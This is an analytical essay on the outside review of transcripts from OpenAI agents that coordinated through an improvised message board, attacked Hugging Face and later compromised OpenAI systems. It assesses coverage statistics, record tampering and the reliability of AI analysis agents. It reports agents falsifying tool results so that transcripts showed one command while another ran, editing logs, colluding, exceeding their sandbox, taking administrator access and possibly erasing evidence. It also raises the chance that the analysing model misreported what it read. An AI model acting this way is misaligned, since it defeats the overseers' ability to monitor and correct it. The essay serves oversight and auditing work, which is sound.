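*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also works for subgroups. The limit is about 0.3 percent for the 1,074 HPIM transcripts from OpenAI's board search, and about 2.5 percent for the 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The second limit is higher because there are fewer transcripts, so it isn't evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to warn anyone.

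The same arithmetic weakens another of the reviewers' negative findings. They saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task, but they looked for this in only 10 to 30 transcripts. The upper limit is about 10 percent for 30 transcripts and 26 percent for ten, where the sample is too small for the shortcut and I used the exact calculation. A sizeable minority of agents could therefore have misunderstood the task without appearing in the sample.

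The rule of three treats the transcripts as a sample of how agents like these behave. Nearly complete records can give a firmer answer to the narrower question of whether any agent in July did a particular thing. *Missing data as data* uses the example of a city where nobody reports a burglary. If 99 percent of residents have answered truthfully, burglary is at least rare, but the same result from 10 percent of residents is much weaker evidence. By the final visit, the reviewers were close to the 99 percent case for agents that posted on the board.

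### Instances that cluster

Both calculations assume that cases are independent, but the July cases were not, because the agents ran on the same two models, read the same messages and gave each other assignments. If three instances of a behaviour occurred in one transcript, reviewers without that transcript would miss all three. With a sensitivity of 0.8, the chance of missing all three is then 70 percent at coverage of 0.3, compared with 44 percent if the instances were independent. At coverage of 0.9, it is 11 percent rather than 2 percent.

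Clustering weakens the rule of three in a similar way. If the 1,300 agents had worked in 40 teams, and members of a team had always made the same choice about warning a human, the transcripts would contain only 40 independent cases, and the upper limit would be 7.5 percent instead of 0.23 percent. The real agents behaved less uniformly, but nobody knows how many independent cases their transcripts contain. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual statistical correction for clustering also gives unreliable intervals when samples are small. The intervals for message tracing avoid the clustering problem because the reviewers drew individual messages at random.

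### How selection distorts coverage

Average coverage can hide large differences between behaviours. Suppose 300 of 1,000 agents take part in an attack, and a search for signs of intrusion returns the transcripts of 90 percent of the attackers and 5 percent of the others. The reviewers receive 305 transcripts, about 30 percent of the total, and 89 percent of them come from attackers. Anyone who treated these transcripts as typical would greatly overestimate how many agents took part.

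The same selection would also hide agents that behaved well. If three of the agents outside the attack had tried to warn a human, the relevant coverage would be 0.05, not the average of 0.3. At a sensitivity of 0.8, the chance of finding none of them would be 88 percent, about twice the chance calculated from the average. Drawing a random sample from the 305 transcripts would not help, because the sample would have the same bias.

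OpenAI chose the early July transcripts in roughly this way, by searching for signs of the intrusion, but the bias seems to have been milder. The early set and the board search add up to about 1,480 transcripts, but the combined set held about 1,300, so roughly 180 were in both. These 180 were about 15 percent of the agents that the board search found, and they probably wrote most of the 25 percent of attack-related messages that OpenAI could trace. The early search therefore appears to have favoured agents active in the attack while missing most of the attack-related messages. These estimates all depend on rounded totals.

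By the same arithmetic, about 100 of the early transcripts did not appear in the board search. Some may show agents that took part in the intrusion without using the board, and others may fall outside the dates or the test the search covered. Wijk and colleagues do not describe them separately.

The final test could not reveal agents that stayed off the board, such as one that attacked Hugging Face on its own. OpenAI had found the transcripts by searching for the board's address, and the test messages came from the same board, so an agent that posted one would normally have had the address in its transcript. The result of 99 out of 100 is good evidence that OpenAI's search worked and that OpenAI handed over almost everything the search should have found. The test also counted messages instead of agents, so an agent that posted 500 messages had 500 times the weight of an agent that posted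 one, and an agent that only read had none.

The total used to calculate coverage matters just as much. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If there were 20,000 or more, the 1,300 transcripts were at most about 7 percent of the runs. That would be the coverage for estimating how often agents cheated on their own, even though coverage of activity on the board was over 90 percent.

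Some transcripts were cut off early, so coverage is lower for what agents did at the end of a run, including submitting their answers. The missing text is therefore not a random sample of the transcripts.

### Messages sent elsewhere

The message sample came from one location in Artifactory. Agents also communicated through another part of its cache, through the descriptive fields of stored items, and by requesting discussion pages with invented names. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 percent of the unauthorised communication within Artifactory. The reviewers found this consistent with what they had seen but did not investigate it carefully.

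Even if the transcripts contained none of the remaining 5 percent, their agents would still account for about 94 percent of the communication within Artifactory (0.95 × 0.99). The true figure is probably higher, because agents on the main board also used the other channels, and their transcripts include those messages.

Agents also exchanged files outside Artifactory, through an external service and datasets on Hugging Face. The reviewers' searches suggested that these exchanges were a small minority of the communication. However, the searches covered transcripts of agents selected mainly because they had used the board, which is a poor way to find agents that had relied on other channels.

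The reviewers worked directly with only the 1.2 million entries that began with "zz", out of about 20 million in the full copy of this part of the cache. They and an OpenAI researcher also examined the other 18.8 million and concluded that these did not look like deliberate communication. They relied partly on a random sample chosen by GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could have missed a small number of messages in an unusual format.

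### Weeks without records

Coverage is zero for any date without records. With c = 0, the formula gives (1 − 0)^m = 1, so the reviewers are certain to find nothing from that date, however much happened and however well they search.

The formal July window lasted 18 days, but almost all the records come from the last seven. If relevant activity had been spread evenly across the window, 90 percent coverage of those seven days would be only 35 percent coverage of the whole window. At a sensitivity of 0.8, the chance of missing all three of three instances would then be 37 percent, close to the figure for the early transcripts. The even spread is only an assumption for the calculation. With so few records from the first eleven days, the review can't establish how much activity they contained.

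High coverage from July 7 to 13 therefore supports conclusions about other weeks only if there is reason to think that the same models were working on comparable tasks in those weeks, with the same opportunities to find one another and the same controls in place. There are clear reasons to doubt this for the days just before July 7, because OpenAI paused a number of evaluations after a security investigation began on July 5, and then launched several very large experiments on the fresh copy of Artifactory. The earlier days might have contained less misconduct as a result, but agents were already using a shared board in the one transcript from June 26, and OpenAI has said that agents used improvised boards in training from May onwards.

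A small random sample from another week would be more useful here than more transcripts from July 7 to 13. If OpenAI had supplied 60 randomly chosen runs from late June and none had used a shared board, the rule of three would have put the upper limit on the share of runs that used one in that period at about 5 percent. This assumes that the runs were independent and the search missed nothing.

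## When the records or their readers may be wrong

Estimates of coverage assume that each transcript truthfully records what its agent did. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence that an agent had falsified tool results (the output an agent receives after running a command) in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 July transcripts, or about 7 percent. The analysis agents that read the transcripts also made mistakes.

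### Falsified tool results

At least a dozen agents worked on ways to falsify results and shared their advances on the message board. By the end of July 9, at least 30 agents had added false text to a genuine result. On July 11 they learned to hide the genuine result too, and then to make the transcript show one command while the machine ran another. After that, a reviewer could no longer assume that an agent had run the command shown in its transcript.

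All the cases the reviewers found were small tests and easy to recognise. In one, a command that should have printed one word appeared to print another, and the agent noted in its chain of thought that the false result had worked. The chain of thought was a useful check because the agents showed little interest in falsifying it. The reviewers searched for agents planning to falsify their reasoning and found none, although they don't know why the agents expected a scorer to ignore it.

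The reviewers expect the true number of cases to be somewhat higher than 96, because the search missed several that they found in other ways. Much of the falsification took place in background programs, whose effects GPT-5.6 Sol had trouble following, and gaps in the transcripts may have hidden more. A few of the 96 could also be false alarms. A few more small tests would make little difference to most of the reviewers' findings, since a transcript with one false result among thousands of genuine ones is still mostly reliable.

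### Could larger tampering have gone unnoticed?

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiently skilled tampering might leave no sign in the transcript. They think this is unlikely because the tests they saw fell far short of tampering that erases its own evidence. If agents had tried to progress from one to the other, some would probably have left intermediate cases, such as a long run of false results with a practical purpose. The reviewers looked for such cases and found none.

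The way the agents worked supports this argument. They experimented openly and made mistakes, some of which crashed their own runs. Even their most advanced method required preparation that appeared in the transcript, so a reviewer could see that an agent had prepared to falsify results, though not necessarily everything it did afterwards. They also had little time to use this method. An agent published it at about 09:30 UTC on July 11, when hundreds of others were turning to Hugging Face, and a large share of the agents stopped running about 16 hours later.

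The message-tracing test also provides some support. If agents had often used false commands to hide what they posted, the board would contain many messages with no matching action in any transcript. Only two of the 100 messages in the final sample had neither a matching action nor an explanation for its absence. The 95 percent interval for two in 100 reaches about 7 percent, so agents can't have hidden a large share of their posts in this way. The test does not cover other actions, such as opening a file.

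The argument is less convincing for one or two skilled agents. It relies on progress being gradual, but the agents' abilities improved in jumps. Once one agent had published a working method, another could have used it successfully on the first attempt, leaving no clumsy trial behind. The argument also relies on the reviewers noticing an intermediate case, but their search had missed some obvious tests, and a more careful falsification would have been harder to find.

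The reviewers saw no agent on the board claim success at ambitious tampering, though they did not look thoroughly. Agents usually shared what they discovered, but at least one considered keeping a method to itself, partly because wider use might lead to a fix. It is unlikely that many agents rewrote large parts of their transcripts, but the evidence can't rule out that a few did.

Agents also tried to change their transcripts. They often edited or deleted log files they could reach, but this did not affect the reviewers' transcripts, which a different system had recorded. The reviewers found no successful attempt before July 13 but could not rule one out after that date, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure.

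### Missing activity

The 3 to 4 percent of activity lost in container resets was lost in waves. One came late on July 9, and two larger ones came late on July 10 and early on July 11, around the time the attack on Hugging Face began. The records may therefore be less complete for some of the most important hours.

There is also weak circumstantial evidence that the agents' experiments with falsifying results caused some resets. If so, a transcript is more likely to have a gap where its agent was tampering, and the average loss understates how much of this behaviour is missing. OpenAI redacted the number of resets and the method for estimating their length, so readers can't check this.

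Other experiments seem to have ended runs. One transcript stops about 22 seconds after its agent first falsified a result. On the evening of July 9, an agent warned the others to abandon a risky test because the volunteers had gone silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the previous five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours.

An unknown share of the transcripts also end too early, and it can be hard to tell which. In the message-tracing test, the message that appeared three and a half hours after its author's transcript stopped came from a background program. Wijk and colleagues think the agent was probably still running and the end of its transcript was missing, but the agent may have finished while its container kept running. A closing entry with the total number of actions would have shown whether the transcript was complete.

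### The copy of the message board

A reset did not affect messages that an agent had already posted, so the board could fill some of the gaps in the transcripts. But the board may be unreliable, because OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it.

The reviewers were mainly concerned about July 19, when agents had administrator access to the cluster (a group of linked machines) that ran Artifactory. The reviewers had no transcripts from that day. In transcripts from other days, agents had little reason to delete or edit messages, and they sometimes tried but never succeeded. The reviewers concluded that significant alteration of the records was unlikely but possible.

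The period of risk was probably longer than one day. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents obtained the key for signing Artifactory's administrator credentials on July 13. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found key material left from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created on July 20. Agents may therefore have been able to alter the board for up to a week before OpenAI copied it, though neither investigation reports that they did.

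Message tracing can't reveal deletions, because it starts with messages that survived. To find deletions, reviewers would have to choose posting actions at random from the transcripts and check whether the resulting messages are in the copy. Wijk and colleagues do not report doing this, but they had some of the material for it. Their separate list of important messages, compiled from the transcripts, contained about 110,000 that seemed distinct, while the copy contained a little over 70,000 messages and files.

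They attribute the difference partly to duplicates but mostly to messages that agents tried and failed to post, often because the messages were too long. This is more plausible than mass deletion. They could have tested their explanation by taking a few hundred messages missing from the copy and checking in the transcripts whether each attempt to post had failed.

A few messages on the board are better protected against tampering. Nineteen agents signed a total of 429 messages on July 13, and a valid signature shows that nobody without the agent's private key has changed the text. But fewer than 1 percent of messages were signed, and a signature can't show that someone deleted a message or prove that a message was true.

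### Reconstructed times

The reviewers estimated when individual actions took place using the times shown when an agent checked the computer's clock or received a dated response from a website. They discarded times that conflicted with the order of the transcript or its start and end times, then estimated when the actions between the remaining times occurred.

If an agent saw the time t₁ at step a and t₂ at step b, the estimate for a step k between them is

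t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (k − a)/(b − a)

This method, called linear interpolation, treats every step as equally long. Suppose an agent's clock reads 10:00 at step 100 and 10:50 at step 200. The estimate for step 150 is then 10:25. But if one command near the beginning took 40 minutes and the other steps split the remaining 10 minutes evenly, the true time would be about 10:45. The method therefore works best when the known times are close together.

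The reviewers estimated times before the first known time and after the last by projecting from nearby known times, if at least four of those times fitted a straight line well. Otherwise they interpolated to the transcript's approximate start or end. They also adjusted for container resets, but OpenAI redacted the details.

Wijk and colleagues tested the method on about 139,000 known times. They hid each one in turn, estimated it from the others and compared the estimate with the known time. Half the errors were under about 12 seconds, 90 percent under about one minute, and 99.8 percent under five minutes. The largest was about nine hours, but the fifth largest was only about 20 minutes.

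These results are good, but the test favours easy cases. Agents often saw the time repeatedly within a short period, so a hidden time usually had another close by. The test could not include actions in the middle of long stretches with no known times, because there was nothing to compare the estimates with. The reviewers also tested only times that had another known time both before and after them, so the test barely measured accuracy at the beginnings and ends of transcripts.

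OpenAI provided a more independent check by retrieving the true times of 20 actions. The agent had seen the time at ten of them, and the reviewers had those right to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between known times, and the reviewers' estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. Even if these ten were a fair sample, up to 26 percent of such estimates could have much larger errors. Neither check helps readers much in judging the estimated time of an action after the last known time in a transcript.

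The known times also came from tool results, which some agents could falsify. The reviewers report no sign that agents falsified the clock, and their consistency checks would have caught a badly wrong time. A larger random sample of times from OpenAI's own systems, including the beginnings and ends of runs, would have guarded against this risk and covered the untested parts of the transcripts.

Errors of even a few minutes in the estimated times can affect which agent gets credit for discovering a method. At least three agents appear to have falsified results shortly before the agent whose method first spread on the board. The reviewers suggest that the earlier agents may not have publicised their methods well, or that the estimated times may be wrong.

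### GPT-5.6 Sol as a reader

The reviewers relied on analysis agents because they could not have read the transcripts themselves. Even at a cautious estimate of 2 million tokens per transcript, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and often directed other agents. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much for the reviewers to check in full.

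The reviewers mostly read passages that analysis agents had selected, along with some random ones and some that OpenAI's researchers had pointed out. So they could correct a bad description of a selected passage more easily than find an important passage that the agents had missed.

Wijk and colleagues describe several errors that they were slow to notice. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data while preparing an early chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent with a broad instruction to look for interesting behaviour made many claims that closer examination did not support. GPT-5.6 Terra, the model that sorted messages by subject, was so poor at distinguishing attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer that the reviewers merged the two categories.

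GPT-5.6 Sol returned ten examples in the search for agents that had considered warning a human, but only three to six were real. People can check ten examples and remove the false ones. Finding the cases the search missed is much harder, because they could be anywhere in the other transcripts.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to accept the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. For example, one July agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, under a harmless-looking description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the reviewers asked a second agent to look again, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents on the board had approved it.

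The Indian Express reported that Hjalmar Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" and Ryan Greenblatt called the AIs "a little bit sloppy". Wijk also said that the July agents' private vocabulary, such as "poisoned", often confused the analysis. An agent called itself poisoned if it had seen its flag in a way it thought would disqualify it. A reader who doesn't know this could easily misunderstand why the agent was willing to sacrifice its run.

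The reviewers worried that this credulity made the July agents' reasoning look too innocent and their coordination too impressive. A charitable reader is likely to understate deception, so the conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive people needs more caution than the finding that hundreds attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's researchers also had the impression that deception was rare, and their own search for severe cases had found nothing notable so far. But that search was unfinished, and the reviewers do not say which models carried it out.

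GPT-5.6 Sol may also have deliberately misreported what it read. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on this model, and they cooperated with others in activity they knew to be unauthorised. Wijk and colleagues thought that reading so many examples of agents colluding might make an analysis agent more inclined to collude. They noticed no specific lies, but were not confident that they would have detected one.

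The known errors look more like carelessness than a cover-up. Inventing differences between datasets would not have protected anyone, and the analysis agents reported a great deal that reflected badly on the July agents. However, if an analysis agent had deliberately left out a damaging passage, it would look like an ordinary oversight. That is hard to rule out when one model does nearly all the reading.

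The reviewers say that METR's earlier work had also found AI agents unreliable at this kind of analysis, and that better instructions helped somewhat. They believe that a competent person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. The reviewers worked closely with the analysis agents, but their judgements do not include an error rate that a reader could apply to the July findings.

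### Making records and readers more reliable

The best protection against false records is a log that the agent can't write to. The July transcripts partly met this standard, since agents could not change them by editing the files in their containers. But they still depended on results that passed through software the agents could alter. A safer system would record commands and network connections from outside the machine the agent controls, and regularly copy the log to storage with separate credentials. A daily copy of the message board would have preserved most of its contents from before July 13.

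Investigators can also make later changes visible by storing a hash with each entry. Each hash is a short code calculated from the entry and the previous hash, so if someone changes an old entry, the stored hashes no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so an outside party should keep a copy of the latest one. Hashes can't show whether an entry was true when it was written.

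A second, independent record helps with that problem. It could come from another organisation, as Hugging Face's logs did, or from a separate system at the same company. It should be hard for one agent to alter both records. Reviewers could then choose actions at random and ask the company to confirm each one from the second record, as OpenAI did for the 20 times.

A different model used as a second reader would be less likely to share the first reader's blind spots or loyalties. Comparing the two models' findings would also help reviewers estimate how many cases both had missed. Suppose one model finds 30 real cases, another finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The first model found 12 of the second's 20 cases, or 60 percent. If it found the same share of all cases, the total would be about 50. The two models together found 38, so both would have missed about 12. This estimate would be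 too low if both tended to miss the same subtle cases, which is more likely for models with similar training.

Confidentiality makes this harder, because the reviewers could study the July logs only in OpenAI's offices. Using a rival's commercial service would usually mean sending the transcripts outside those offices. Reviewers could avoid this by running a model with publicly available weights on OpenAI's machines, though a weaker model might make more mistakes.

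People should also check random samples, including material that the models classified as unimportant. If they found no falsification in 100 of the roughly 1,200 July transcripts where none had been reported, as many as 36 of the 1,200 could still contain it. Reading 100 complete transcripts of 2 million tokens each would take one person about five working years, so in practice people would have to read random passages. These can help show whether a model's summaries are fair, but are unlikely to include a single false result among millions of tokens.

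When a behaviour is rare, reviewers could add known examples of it to copies of the transcripts and count how many the model finds. If it finds 16 of 20, its sensitivity to examples of that kind is about 80 percent. The added examples should range from obvious tests to careful deception, because a model that finds only the obvious ones could still miss the tampering that matters most.

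## What other records showed about the weeks outside the review

Several sets of records cover events that the transcripts from July 7 to 13 do not. Hugging Face had its own logs of the attack. OpenAI's technical report draws on internal records going back to April, and outsiders have since found what appear to be messages from OpenAI's agents on a public website. Agents were leaving each other notes by May 12, and OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym runs only on July 19. The week that Wijk and colleagues could read in detail is about a tenth of the time between those two dates.

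### Hugging Face's timeline

Hugging Face published its reconstruction on July 27. In the summary Schneier quotes, the first recovered action was at 02:28 UTC on July 9 and the last at 14:14 UTC on July 13. Hugging Face matched its own logs with logs its staff had retrieved from the hijacked outside server that the agents used as a base.

The timeline starts two days before the break-in because the outside server's logs start then. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze, lists 3,779 actions on July 9, 1,135 on July 10, 7,677 on July 11, 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11, so at least 28 percent of the actions came before they got in. Fortune also reported that most of the actions failed. The total of about 17,600 therefore measures how much activity Hugging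 Face could recover, and is a poor measure of the damage.

Hugging Face first reported, in its initial notice, that the intruder moved through its clusters "over a weekend". It later corrected its wording on how long the incident lasted. According to Dubach, the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face's systems. The original wording was nearly right for the shorter period, which ran from Saturday, July 11 to Monday, July 13, but it left out the preparation.

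The two durations were easy to confuse. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* described both as periods before the attack, although both include it. It also described two models as two agents. Dubach argues that the duration matters because it determines which logs investigators should search and which safeguards were in place. Someone looking for the agents' preparations needs the longer period, while a customer asking how long its files were exposed needs the shorter one.

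Hugging Face's experience also shows that a search can miss much of what complete records contain. The agents had encoded their traffic, and according to noze, a simple search of the logs found only 25 percent of the secrets revealed by reproducing the encoding. The simple search found at most 25 percent of all the secrets in the traffic, because Hugging Face could not decode everything.

Hugging Face did not use OpenAI's models for this work. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights. GPT-5.6 Sol's reading weaknesses, which affected the outside review, therefore could not have affected Hugging Face's account in the same way.

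### Warning signs before July 7

OpenAI lists events from April 20 onwards in its technical report. The table gives the main ones before the reviewed week and what OpenAI staff noticed at the time.

| Date | What agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 | Wrote a file to Artifactory, the first known case | Nothing reported |
| May 12 | Left a note asking other agents for a missing file | Nothing reported |
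| May 26 | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, a team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 26 | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | On June 27, responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board |
| July 4 | Made Artifactory unavailable through sustained heavy use | On July 5, responders found the administrator-level compromise and took Artifactory offline |

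One of OpenAI's teams had seen the central elements of its agents' behaviour about eight weeks before the company linked those agents to the Hugging Face attack. A reader who knew only the reviewed week might think OpenAI learned of the behaviour after the attack. On June 27, the on-call staff understood that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and reach other machines, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board or its importance in early July. It accepts that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

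OpenAI also says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the July breach. That may be true, but an alert reached its staff on June 27 and the run continued. Better detection would have helped only if the people who received the alert had responded differently than staff did in June.

The earlier events change the account of how the July message board began. Wijk and colleagues based their explanation on the founder's transcript. OpenAI adds that it had trained HPIM while agents already had an unintended message board and internet access. When it later reviewed training records, it found that agents had improvised ways to communicate and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. The founder worked out during its run that folder names could carry messages, but the idea of contacting other agents was probably not new to it.

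Training also rewarded other misconduct. In one task, an agent had to give a social-media post a particular time, but its interface didn't allow this. The agent took administrator control of its environment, changed the time and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to HPIM. In one such run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, increased sharply.

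These findings concern a cause that the outside reviewers had agreed not to examine, but they rest on OpenAI's searches of its own records. The charts cover individual training runs, one of them only in part, so they can't show how common the behaviour was across OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's technical report also leaves it unclear whether some of the records that the reviewers lacked still exist. OpenAI has said that its switch to a fresh copy of Artifactory erased the earlier message board. In the technical report, it says it took the compromised copy offline on July 5 and "preserved its storage". It also gives the times, to the minute, of the first board message on May 12 and a message on a second copy of Artifactory on June 17. These statements may be compatible, since the new copy could have started empty while the old data remained in storage. OpenAI may also have taken the times from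 other logs. But if the old messages survived, investigators could still partly fill the gap from June 26 to July 6.

### The compromise of OpenAI's own systems

The reviewed week ended on July 13. Agents stole a signing key that day, and other agents used it to regain administrator access to Artifactory on July 19. OpenAI says these later agents ran on a different internal model. According to OpenAI, that model was from the same family as Astra, the flagship it was then preparing, but had different post-training (the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour).

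From Artifactory, the agents gained full control of the cloud system that managed a group of OpenAI's machines. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created connections that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure to the internet. In another run that day, agents used a publicly known flaw to take over the machine their environment was running on.

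The first alert came at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read the secrets and created a new administrator account. OpenAI's table also lists a "cleanup" at 17:11 that removed some of what the agents had created. OpenAI does not say who carried it out. Responders had not yet begun stopping the runs, so agents may have been removing evidence of what they had done.

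OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. But the attack's aftermath contributed to the compromise of OpenAI. The review stopped on July 13, so it could show agents obtaining the key but not how a later model used it. The summary on Redwood Research's site lists both this compromise and the earlier training incidents as outside the review's scope.

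### The German wiki

On September 4, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published evidence that OpenAI agents had used DseWiki as another message board. DseWiki is a little-used German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit. Reuters reported that Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Byrd had found the activity in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised behaviour by AI agents.

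The agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on May 11 and succeeded on May 24, according to tbreak (2026), a technology site. Activity rose sharply in June, when agents began to address one another and share answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers told Reuters that they had found more than 15,000 edits. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names. One edit can contain several messages, which might explain the difference, and the number of agents may differ from the number of names.

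The evidence that the edits came from OpenAI is circumstantial but strong. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reported that agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher". Server logs also pointed to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Neither fact proves much alone, because anyone can choose such a name and many organisations rent computers from Azure.

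The timing makes a hoax unlikely. If the wiki's dates are right, the messages appeared weeks before the public knew that OpenAI's agents used improvised message boards. OpenAI's technical report later described agents in training that traded answers to test questions through public-looking web addresses, which is close to what happened on the wiki. A hoaxer would have had to anticipate this behavior and write thousands of messages on a site that hardly anyone visited.

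OpenAI's reply also suggests that the agents were its own. A spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. The spokesperson did not clearly admit that the agents were OpenAI's, and six days later Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) still described them as "believed to be OpenAI's". The edits very probably came from OpenAI's agents, but a matching transcript from OpenAI would settle the question.

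The public messages are much weaker evidence of what the agents were supposed to be doing. Ars Technica thought the agents were probably in a test of their hacking abilities. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, described the test as some kind of web research benchmark. The agents' instructions would show what the task was, but outsiders had only the agents' posts.

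If the attribution is right, OpenAI's chronology also needs correcting. OpenAI dates the "earliest confirmed file written to an external platform" to May 26, but the first successful edit to the wiki came two days earlier. A page edit may not count as a file, but a reader would naturally take OpenAI's entry as the date its agents began writing to outside websites. The earliest confirmed case shows only that they had begun by then.

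There is also no reason to think the researchers found every site. Axios reported that volunteers began finding others within hours. The search was more likely to turn up neglected sites, because the owners of a busy one would probably have noticed thousands of strange edits and removed them.

### The Medicare portal

On June 18, an OpenAI agent accessed an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government on September 10. This attribution is firmer than the one for the wiki because it comes from OpenAI, which had no obvious reason to claim an incident its agents had not caused. Establishing what the agent did in the portal would require the portal's own records.

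The access took place eight days before the outside review's formal window began. The transcripts from July 7 to 13 could not have shown it. The government heard about it 12 weeks after it happened. OpenAI had found out at some point in August, between 10 and 40 days before the government did.

OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, mentions neither the portal nor the wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that politicians were questioning how open the company had been. OpenAI's report covers more than the Hugging Face incident in its title, which weakens the company's seemingly reasonable defence of leaving out the wiki. It also describes the use of Hugging Face accounts on May 26, which OpenAI said came from unrelated research, and the compromise of July 19, which OpenAI included "to provide a more complete account".

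By that standard, the wiki and the portal also belonged in the report, if OpenAI knew about them in time. It may not have known, since the researchers found the wiki activity only in late August and OpenAI may have learned of the Medicare access after the report was finished.

Fortune had reported in late July that OpenAI had found no other activity of the same severity or scale. The wiki does not clearly contradict this, because posting on a neglected website is much less serious than breaking into a company. But it does show why a report of what OpenAI had found by July should not reassure anyone about what had happened by then.

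### Where independent records agree

Breached.Company (2026), a security news site, says four independent accounts of the July attack support one another: OpenAI's, Hugging Face's, the METR and Redwood review, and one from JFrog, the maker of Artifactory. But the METR and Redwood reviewers worked from OpenAI's records, so they and OpenAI relied on the same evidence when both put the first theft of files from a Hugging Face server at about 04:40 UTC on July 11. The site also gives an imprecise date for the attack, "the weekend of July 14", although July 14 was a Tuesday.

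Hugging Face's records are the best check on OpenAI's. Besides the two matching credentials, Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory system and the same outside storage account in its own investigation. All three matches would be very hard to explain if the companies were looking at different attacks.

Other companies confirm narrower points. Modal, a cloud computing company, hosted the outside server for a customer. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, as confirming that "the rogue agent" had used the server. OpenAI says that JFrog helped reproduce the flaws in Artifactory, so OpenAI's description is no longer the only evidence that they exist.

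The date the agents lost access to Hugging Face is also reliable, because Hugging Face's logs and OpenAI's transcripts both indicate July 13. The logs come from the defender and the transcripts from the attackers, and neither company could have produced the other's records.

Comparing the two records also shows that the attack continued for more than a day without its main coordinators, which the transcripts had left open. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents, including the eleven most important coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on July 12. Hugging Face recovered about 5,000 actions from July 12 and 13, and OpenAI dates the download of Hugging Face's source code to shortly before 01:00 on July 13. The coordinators may have been important in organising the attack, but the remaining agents could carry on without them.

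### Where the accounts conflict

| Question | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| How did the agents get into Hugging Face? | Hugging Face, July 16: two routes, both of which ran the intruder's code | Hugging Face, July 27: one route only exposed files, and the other ran code |
| When did they first have full control inside the outside server? | Hugging Face: 04:01 UTC on July 9 | OpenAI: 11:34 UTC on July 9 |
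| When did OpenAI first contact Hugging Face? | Willison's timeline: July 16 | OpenAI: July 17 |
| Did falsified results reach the logs? | OpenAI: no observed attempt affected what its graders or monitors saw | Wijk and colleagues: at least 96 transcripts contained them |
| How many ExploitGym tasks are impossible? | Wijk and colleagues: an estimated 30 to 40 percent | OpenAI: no model has solved 22 percent |

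Hugging Face's later account of how the agents got in is more reliable than its first. The company had finished much more of its analysis by July 27, and OpenAI's records support the later account. OpenAI says the agents first obtained files without running commands, then ran their first command on a Hugging Face machine about eleven and a half hours later. Anyone who relied on the first notice would not have known about that interval, during which the agents already held live credentials.

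For the outside server, Hugging Face's earlier time is probably better because it comes from the server's own logs. OpenAI calls its time the "first confirmed" one, so there may have been earlier cases. Its table also records agents at 03:32 sharing instructions for breaking into the server, about half an hour before Hugging Face's time. The difference of seven and a half hours doesn't affect the order of the main events, but it shows that OpenAI's table can miss events even though it gives times to the minute.

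The date when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face matters less. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* gives it as July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. In both versions, OpenAI first approached Hugging Face as a worried customer, before it knew its own agents were responsible.

The disagreement about falsified results is more serious, because it affects whether readers can trust the transcripts. OpenAI's statement is in a passage about how the models behaved in training, so OpenAI may not have meant to include July. It may also have meant only attempts to erase or edit logs, which failed. If it meant that no false result reached any log, the 96 transcripts contradict the statement. The two reports came out on the same day, and OpenAI's does not discuss the difference.

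The figures for impossible tasks probably measure different things. A task that is impossible to solve through the intended flaw can still be solvable through another, so the reviewers' figure could be higher even if both figures are correct.

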